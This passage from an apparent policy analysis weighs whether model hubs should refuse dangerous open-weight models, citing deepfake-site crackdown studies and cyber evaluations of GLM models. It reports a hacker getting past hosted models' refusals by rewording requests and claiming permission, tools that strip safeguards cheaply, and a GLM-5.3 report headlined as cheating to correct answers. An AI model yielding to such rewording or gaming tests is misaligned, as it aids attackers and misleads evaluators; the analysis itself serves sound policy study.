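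They needed an estimate of how many fakes people would have posted if neither event had happened. For each site, they built a "synthetic control" from sections devoted to other kinds of pornography. The estimated effect in week t is

effect = Y(t) − [w₁X₁(t) + w₂X₂(t) + …]

where Y is the number of posts in the section for fakes, each X is the number in another section, and the weights w add up to 1. The researchers chose the weights so that the mixture followed the fakes section as closely as possible before the two events.

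| Site and section | Extra posts a week after the events | Average posts a week over the study |
|---|---|---|
| Site A, fakes and deepfakes | 737 | about 1,500 |
| Site B, AI-generated | 103 | about 900 |
| 4chan, adult requests | 3,294 | about 10,000 |

In a sample of 1,000 opening posts on 4chan's board, 86% asked for a synthetic sexual image of someone. On Site B, posts tagged "Fakes" or "Celebrities" did not change significantly.

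To check whether the increases could be due to chance, the researchers repeated the analysis, treating each of the other sections in turn as the affected one. The three increases in the table stood out more than any of the results for those sections. The 4chan result is less secure than the other two because there were only nine other sections to compare, which made 0.10 the smallest possible p-value, and because the site was offline for part of April.

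The study gives good evidence that posting did not fall on these sites, but much weaker evidence that MrDeepfakes users moved there. MrDeepfakes had 48,734 posts over about seven years, or roughly 130 a week, while Site A alone gained 737 a week. Unless MrDeepfakes had become far busier towards the end, most of the extra posts must have come from elsewhere.

Better generators are a likely cause of the increase. They make fakes easier to produce but have little effect on the other sections, so the synthetic control cannot correct for them. Posting on Site A also began to rise in mid-March, before either event. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro suggest that users anticipated the American law or reacted to a British one. They accept that their method cannot separate the possible causes, so their statement that the Act's passage "caused" an increase on Site B is too strong.

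The study also ended in September 2025, more than seven months before platforms had to follow the Act's removal rules, so it did not test their enforcement. It counted posts, not views, so someone who used to watch videos on MrDeepfakes and stopped when it closed would not appear in the data.

### Traffic to nudify sites

There is less evidence on nudify websites, even though they have faced lawsuits, domain seizures and advertising bans. Nobody appears to have published visitor numbers for the same group of sites before and after such an action.

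ISD's *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026) found 181 sites that together had more than 40 million unique visitors a month. Graphika's estimate for September 2023 was 24 million. The increase suggests that the crackdowns have not made the sites rare, but it does not measure the effect of the crackdowns, because the two counts covered different lists of sites and the total might have been higher without the lawsuits.

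The largest site had about 9 million of the visitors, or 22.5%. If a court closed it and half of its visitors moved to the other 180 sites, total traffic would fall by about 11% (0.225 × 0.5). More than half may move, since so many similar sites would remain.

Of the traffic to the ten largest sites, 52.4% came from people who went there directly, without following a link or an advertisement. Removing advertisements and search results would therefore leave most of that traffic in place at first, though it could bring in fewer new customers. Seizing a site's domain should have a greater effect on direct visitors, because the address they know stops working.

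In Indicator's *San Francisco's City Attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*, City Attorney David Chiu said that 11 of the sites his office first targeted in the lawsuit had shut down, "at least in California". A site that blocks only Californians can still serve everyone else, and perhaps some Californians who hide their location. Two defendants had settled, and the city was still trying to deliver legal papers to another.

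Meta sued the Hong Kong company behind the Crush AI network, which had placed thousands of ads on Meta's platforms. The company had repeatedly got around Meta's ad review, according to Indicator. The lawsuit aimed to keep Crush AI's ads off Meta's platforms, so it would not by itself shut down the network's sites.

Lakatos concluded in *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions* that some sites had closed but the industry had adapted. However, not all of the companies with the most leverage had used it. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* reports that five of the leading sites used services from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, and that six out of ten let customers log in with a Google account. The industry's survival therefore does not show that it could withstand such companies withdrawing their services together.

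### Older crackdowns

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro summarise several findings from other markets, where researchers have studied similar questions for longer. In 2018, two large sex advertising sites closed about two weeks after US Congress passed the anti-trafficking bills FOSTA and SESTA. Zeng, Danaher and Smith found in 2022 that the closures had no apparent effect on prostitution arrests or violence against women. Within months, advertisements and visits increased significantly on offshore sites outside US jurisdiction.

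Bans on online communities have a more mixed record. Studies, including research on the groups Reddit banned in 2015, have found less activity and less toxic language on the original platform after a ban. Such studies can miss what people do after they leave. Other studies have followed banned communities to new sites and found that they often relocate, split up or drift towards places with weaker moderation. The closest precedent for the AI cases is Reddit's 2018 ban on its deepfakes community, which was followed a week later by the opening of the website MrDeepfakes.

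Earlier research also found that cutting off payments has limited effects, because operators switch to fringe advertising networks or cryptocurrency. Civitai turned to cryptocurrency after its mainstream payment processor withdrew. The pressure helped change the site's rules on depicting real people, but it could not control what users did with the files.

None of this work directly tested what makes a removal's effect last. The cases suggest that effects last longer when users lose something they cannot easily rebuild. A banned community can move its most committed members to a new site, but it loses the casual visitors who found it on Reddit. It also matters whether the remaining outlets face the same pressure. Site A, which gained many posts after MrDeepfakes closed, appears to ignore removal requests and has no formal procedure for them.

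Model files are hard to remove for good because one volunteer can restore a deleted file for everybody with little effort, much as redistributors keep uncensored language models in circulation. Users mostly lose convenience, such as a searchable catalogue with sample pictures. That may be enough to stop someone with a passing interest, but anyone who learns of an archive of the deleted files gets most of that convenience back.

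Hosted services are easier to disrupt for long periods than downloadable models, because every fake nude a customer orders needs a working server and, on paid sites, a working payment system. If an authority takes down the server, existing customers lose access, whereas they could keep using a model they had downloaded. But closing one of 181 similar sites leaves customers with an easy replacement, so the pressure has to reach many sites at once or the companies they all depend on.

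## Whether model hubs should refuse dangerous open-weight models

Deleting a model from a hub does little about the copies people have already made, so some researchers argue that hubs should keep dangerous open-weight models off their sites from the start. Others think such a duty would inconvenience honest users and barely slow serious criminals. The effect of a refusal depends on who wants the model. Many people who make fake nudes would probably give up if it took much effort, but somebody planning a large cyberattack probably would not.

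### Extra effort and casual users

Kamachee and colleagues argue that hubs amplify harm when they don't look for and remove models designed for sexual abuse. They base this on the claims that a few hubs supply most users and that having to make a little extra effort deters many of them. The second claim is plausible because many of the people who make fake nudes are teenagers, who are unlikely to train a model if they can't find a finished one.

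The paper's evidence on the effect of added effort comes from online piracy. In research it cites, removing links to pirated works from search results increased legal sales by 11–14%, even though determined users could still find the pirated copies. The comparison is limited because someone who can't find a pirated film can buy it, but nobody legally sells fake nudes of a classmate, so a frustrated searcher may try a nudify site instead. The sales figure also doesn't show how many people stopped pirating.

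Kamachee and colleagues add that early releases are hard to correct. LAION, a public collection of links to pictures with captions, came out in March 2022. Researchers found CSAM in it in December 2023, and its maintainers published a cleaned version in August 2024. By then, developers had used the original to train Stable Diffusion and other models that people still use. The clean-up could not undo that training, which a check before publication could have prevented.

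### Does a dominant model give hubs control?

To find out which video generators people use for sexual content, Kamachee and colleagues took ten popular open-weight families and counted search results for each on six Reddit forums, on Civitai and on an archive of Civitai's models. Wan 2.x, from the Chinese company Alibaba, had these shares among the ten:

| What the researchers counted | Wan 2.x's share of sexual results | Wan 2.x's share of other results |
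|---|---|---|
| Search results on Reddit | 40% | 16% |
| Models on Civitai and the archive | 62% | 41% |
| Videos on Civitai | 94% | 91% |

On Reddit, Stable Video Diffusion had an even larger share of the sexual results (46%), so two families accounted for about 86% of them.

The Wan 2.x family accounts for 94% of the sexual videos on Civitai and 91% of the harmless ones, so its share of sexual video mainly reflects its popularity for video in general. A hub that refused it would lose nearly as large a share of the legitimate work as of the sexual material. Much of the sexual material may also be lawful. The researchers used sexual content as a stand-in for NCII because searching for NCII itself would have raised legal and ethical problems.

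The evidence that a few hubs control access is weaker. The researchers examined more than 50 sites, apps and chat servers but kept only those whose search tools let them count results, so Civitai's prominence in the data partly reflects that choice. One of the sites they kept is an archive that exists to get around Civitai's moderation.

When one model dominates, the company that can change it before release has the most control. For Wan 2.x that is Alibaba, which could have offered the model on its own hub, ModelScope, if Hugging Face had refused it. A hub has more influence over the people who make add-ons, because most of them have no hub of their own. Civitai hosts thousands of add-ons called LoRAs that make video generators better at sexual content. Refusing the ones made for undressing real people would leave the general model available for everything else.

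Those LoRAs are hard to identify by name alone. A search for model names containing words such as "realistic", "teen" and "petite" returned more than 26,000 models on Civitai and Hugging Face, but Kamachee and colleagues acknowledge that such a name is not clear evidence of abuse.

### Private copies and foreign hosts

Opponents of a duty point out that skilled people can remove a model's safeguards without a hub's help. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, whose tool Heretic automates the process, calls the safeguards "censorship", according to Stokel-Walker. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) puts the cost of removing them from GLM-5.3, one of the strongest open-weight language models, at about $1,200. A criminal group can easily afford that, though a curious teenager probably can't. If a hub hosts a version with the safeguards already removed, both can download it for free.

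Experts on security and AI disagree about what hubs should do. George Kurtz, who runs the security company CrowdStrike, told Stokel-Walker that models without refusals were "certainly problematic". Andrew Arditi, whose research helped make abliteration possible, said he felt "a bit torn" about whether hubs should host the resulting models.

In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and wants governments to focus on securing computer systems. His main example is a young man in Addis Ababa who hacked at least 14 companies with two hosted models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Each time, the man reworded his request more mildly and insisted he had permission.

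No rule for model hubs would have stopped him, since he used hosted models. But he was not a skilled attacker. He edited his CV on a server he had hacked, which gave researchers his full name and location. If models let people like him break into companies, there are more potential attackers for whom a hub's refusal to offer a model for download would matter.

Uren also describes how police takedowns of criminal services can have lasting effects even when the services return. Bumblebee, a program that criminals use to install other malware, reappeared about five months after police disrupted it in May 2024. In other cases, customers had to spend time rebuilding their methods, and sellers became more careful about whom they dealt with. Removing a model might have a similar but probably weaker effect, because a copied model file, unlike a malware service, does not need working servers.

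Foreign hosts are a bigger obstacle to restricting general models than to restricting altered versions of them. Z.ai, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, could publish its weights on a Chinese hub or its own website if Hugging Face refused them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepts that safety testing would have to be global to be effective, but thinks limited cooperation with China on biological weapons may be possible because it is in China's interest too. In the meantime, an American or European duty on hubs could reduce the audience for altered versions whose makers rely on Hugging Face to reach people.

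### Defenders and the open letter

Security teams need some of the same abilities as attackers. After AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company tried to analyse the attack with hosted models. The models' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so they blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff instead ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines, which also avoided sending the stolen credentials outside the company. Hugging Face advises other defenders to have such a model ready before an attack.

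This is a good argument for hosting capable open-weight models but a much weaker one for hosting uncensored models, since the staff used Z.ai's ordinary release. A hosted service could also approve security teams in advance, though that would help large companies more than a small one that hasn't applied before it discovers a break-in.

In late July, technology companies defended open weights in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter that had more than 270 signatories by 3 August. They conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", but argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that outside researchers can find weaknesses in open models that a company might miss if it kept its model closed. They also warned against letting a few providers control advanced AI.

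Willison (2026) explains in *Open letters about AI development* that the letter was a response to possible government limits on open-weight models. It doesn't cover what a hub should do about a LoRA made to create fake nudes of people. Hugging Face, GitHub and Ollama signed it, as did CrowdStrike, whose chief executive later criticised models without refusals. Those positions are compatible, because a company can oppose a ban on open weights and still want hubs to reject particular altered versions. The signatories ask for protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", and fake nudes have already harmed people.

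Anthropic was the only leading AI developer that declined to sign the letter, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Amodei replied that the company had never advocated a ban on open weights. He wants mandatory tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and doubts the letter's claim that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. Both sides have commercial interests. Anthropic sells access to closed models, while Nvidia, which signed the letter, sells chips to people who run open ones.

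Those interests also make it harder to trust Nvidia, as the future owner of Hugging Face, to decide what others may publish. The law firm Mishcon de Reya warns that restricting access may favour large AI companies. But Hugging Face already makes such decisions, sometimes inconsistently. A public standard with a right of appeal would reduce its discretion.

### When a few users do most of the damage

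A refusal can work well against fake nudes and poorly against cyberattacks even if it stops the same share of each kind of user. Suppose there are casual users (group 1) and skilled users (group 2). The harm it prevents is

s₁n₁h₁ + s₂n₂h₂

where n is the number of people in a group, h is the average harm that each would do, and s is the share that the refusal stops. In the table, the refusal stops 80% of casual users and 10% of skilled ones. All the numbers are invented.

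| | Fake nudes | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| Harm from 1,000 casual users | 1 unit each | 1 unit each |
| Harm from 10 skilled users | 10 units each | 1,000 units each |
| Total harm | 1,100 | 11,000 |
| Harm prevented | 810 (74%) | 1,800 (16%) |

A hub's refusal to host a dangerous model prevents a much smaller share of the harm from cyberattacks, but more harm in absolute terms. Whether that justifies a duty to refuse depends on how much it would hinder defenders.

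The result also changes if the model makes casual users more capable. If it lets 20 of the 1,000 do as much damage as a skilled attacker, the total harm rises to about 31,000 units, and the refusal prevents about 17,800 of them, or 57%. Much of the disagreement about cyber models is therefore about how much they help people who could not otherwise carry out an attack.

The man in Addis Ababa is one example of such help. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe expects open models to help organised criminals too, by letting them use teams of hacking agents for every stage of a break-in. The agents would run on private machines, where no AI company could see what they were doing.

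The size of the strongest models limits casual use somewhat. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Even compressed to four bits each, they need about 377 gigabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary computer has. Many people will therefore use the model through a hosting company, which can apply filters and ban users whatever the hub does.

Biological weapons are a more extreme case, because a single success could kill a very large number of people. Defenders can fix a software flaw and send out the update within days. With biology, Amodei worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn widely available materials into a pandemic virus, while vaccines and other defences would take years. The attacker would still have to do the laboratory work. But if Amodei is right about the imbalance, giving everyone the same model would not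 help both sides equally. The open letter's argument about defenders concerns cybersecurity, and the letter does not discuss biology.

### Four to seven months behind

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how far open models trail closed ones at hacking. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. GLM-5.2, an open model released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. AISI also tested models on a simulated company network, where an attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a closed model nearly seven months older.

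The overall gap between open and closed models was four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests, and the simulated networks had no active defenders. AISI's figures also came too early to show whether open models would match the sudden improvement in closed ones that spring.

*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), similarly puts the model's hacking ability level with that of Opus 4.6, released in February. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, even when testers used known tricks to get around its safeguards, but it never refused in ten tasks that required building an exploit. It also answered more sensitive biology questions than American models did, and in more detail. CAISI did not check whether those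 answers were correct, so the result shows that the safeguards are weaker, but not necessarily that the answers would help an attacker.

These tests left the model's own refusals in place, so they understate what a determined user could get.

### Z.ai's two-week delay

On 14 August 2026, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for about two weeks, while it tested the model and strengthened its safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. KrASIA reports that Z.ai initially limited the most sensitive functions to selected partners and verified users. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, Z.ai acknowledged that it would lose control over how people altered or used the model once the weights were public.

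Z.ai's own tests showed why it was cautious. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can get in exploiting known flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, compared with 24.4% for GLM-5.2. Anthropic's restricted model Mythos 5 scored 78.0%, Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters.

Anthropic's researchers tested GLM-5.3 after its release. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) identifies the safeguards as the main concern, because simple techniques got around them in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. According to Vonk, GLM-5.3 produced 50 complete exploits in 410 attempts (12%) in Anthropic's browser test, six fewer than Claude Mythos Preview. The difference is small enough to be chance. Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview in April because of its hacking ability, so the open model caught up on this test in about five months.

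Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but other testers also found GLM-5.3 capable. In September, CAISI judged it the most cyber-capable open-weight model, and Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the testing company Irregular got it to complete multistage attacks. There was more reason to doubt the alarm in July, when American and British government testers found that Kimi K3, another leading open-weight model, never managed to run code of its choice, the most serious result, on any of ExploitBench's 41 flaws.

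Z.ai's two-week delay was short compared with the lead that closed models already give defenders, adding 7% to 12% to AISI's gap of four to seven months. Anthropic's partners used their early access to Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, but somebody still has to fix each one and persuade users to install the update. The delay was useful mainly for testing GLM-5.3 itself.

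### Comparing the options

A duty to refuse dangerous models could take several forms, and some protections do not involve refusal at all.

| Option | Who decides | What it costs | What it would stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| No duty | Uploaders, within the hub's own rules | Nothing for the hub; victims bear the harm | Whatever the hub chooses to remove |
| Removal on notice | The hub, after a complaint | Staff time and some wrongful removals | Openly abusive models, after some people have copied them |
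| Gated access | The developer or hub, for each applicant | Vetting, and delays for independent researchers | Most casual users, until somebody leaks the file |
| Testing before upload | A public body or the hub | Computing, expert staff and later releases | Models that fail the test, on hubs that take part |
| A delay for defenders | The developer or a regulator | Later access for honest users | Attacks on flaws that defenders fix in time |
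| Safeguards built in by the developer | The developer | Extra training and possibly some lost abilities | Casual misuse on every hub, until somebody removes them |

EU law already gives model hubs some duty to act, because hosts there risk losing their safe harbour if they ignore a clear report of illegal content. Removing a model after a report suits a LoRA whose page advertises nude images of a named woman, but it works poorly for a model like GLM-5.3, because people around the world would have downloaded it before anyone complained about its abilities.

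Gated access has to include checks on who applicants are and what they need the model for, beyond the acceptance of conditions that Audnai's remaining GLM-5.3 version requires of visitors. Even then, a single leak would make the weights public. If a developer approved 500 applicants and each had an independent 0.5% chance of leaking the file, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰, or about 92%. Giving applicants access to a server, as Z.ai did at first, avoids that risk but removes the privacy that Hugging Face's investigators wanted.

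Testing the strongest models before upload would be affordable. AISI estimates that a run of 100 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes) on its simulated network cost $46 with GLM-5.2, so ten runs would cost $460. AISI's 70 short tasks, with five attempts of up to 2.5 million tokens each, would add at most about $400 at the same rate. The computing for one large model would cost less than $1,000, plus about $1,200 if testers first had to remove its refusals. Paying the experts who design and interpret the tests would cost far more.

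A hub could not test millions of repositories, but it would not have to. Removing a model's refusals does not usually give it new hacking skills, so testers could examine the original once and apply the result to copies that software traces back to it. Fine-tunes that add skills would need their own tests. Amodei's proposal would exempt less capable models, including those from startups and universities. If a public body set the threshold and ran the tests, a hub would only have to check whether a powerful new model had passed.

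Deciding what counts as failing is difficult. GLM-5.3's ability to build exploits is dangerous if criminals use it, but useful to companies testing their own software. A strict threshold would also encourage developers to publish in another country, where both attackers and defenders could still download the model. A strict threshold is easier to justify for biology, because far fewer people need detailed help with dangerous viruses, and those who do could apply for supervised access.

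Delaying a model's release helps protect software, because defenders can use the time to find and fix flaws, but it does little against biological threats, because a few extra weeks would not produce a vaccine. Security researchers often give companies about 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it. Waiting that long to release highly capable models would be much more useful than waiting two weeks, but each developer has a commercial reason not to be the only one that waits.

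### Safeguards in the model itself

A developer's safeguards have a clear advantage over a hub's refusal because they stay in the file when somebody uploads it elsewhere. The best evidence comes from Stable Diffusion 2.0, which was trained on filtered data. Kamachee and colleagues searched for three sexual terms among Civitai pictures and found 128 results made with the 2.x versions, compared with more than 179,000 made with the 1.x versions. Some of that gap reflects the lower popularity of 2.x, but Reddit users also complained that it was bad at nudity.

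Filtering training data does not always work. Alibaba reported filtering inappropriate content from Wan 2.1's training data, but people still widely used the model to make sexual videos. The company gave almost no details, so outsiders can't tell whether the filter was weak or users later trained the model on the kind of content it removed. Developers can also train an unwanted ability out of a finished model. Most methods for doing this are easy to reverse, though one newer method withstood up to 2,500 steps of further training on sexual images.

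Hacking ability is harder to remove because it overlaps with ordinary programming. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws, and the model's ability to exploit them grew faster than the company had intended. Filtering out everything useful for an attack would probably also make a model worse at fixing software.

Few developers of video models describe any of these measures. Of the ten families that Kamachee and colleagues examined, only one, Nvidia's Cosmos, came with more than a brief account of safeguards added after the initial training. None reported testing whether further training could undo the protections, and only one developer replied to the researchers' questions. A hub could require developers to describe their safeguards and any tests of them before it hosts a major new model. This would show users and regulators which developers had tested their safeguards. It would take little staff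 time, and the hub would not have to judge whether the model is too dangerous.
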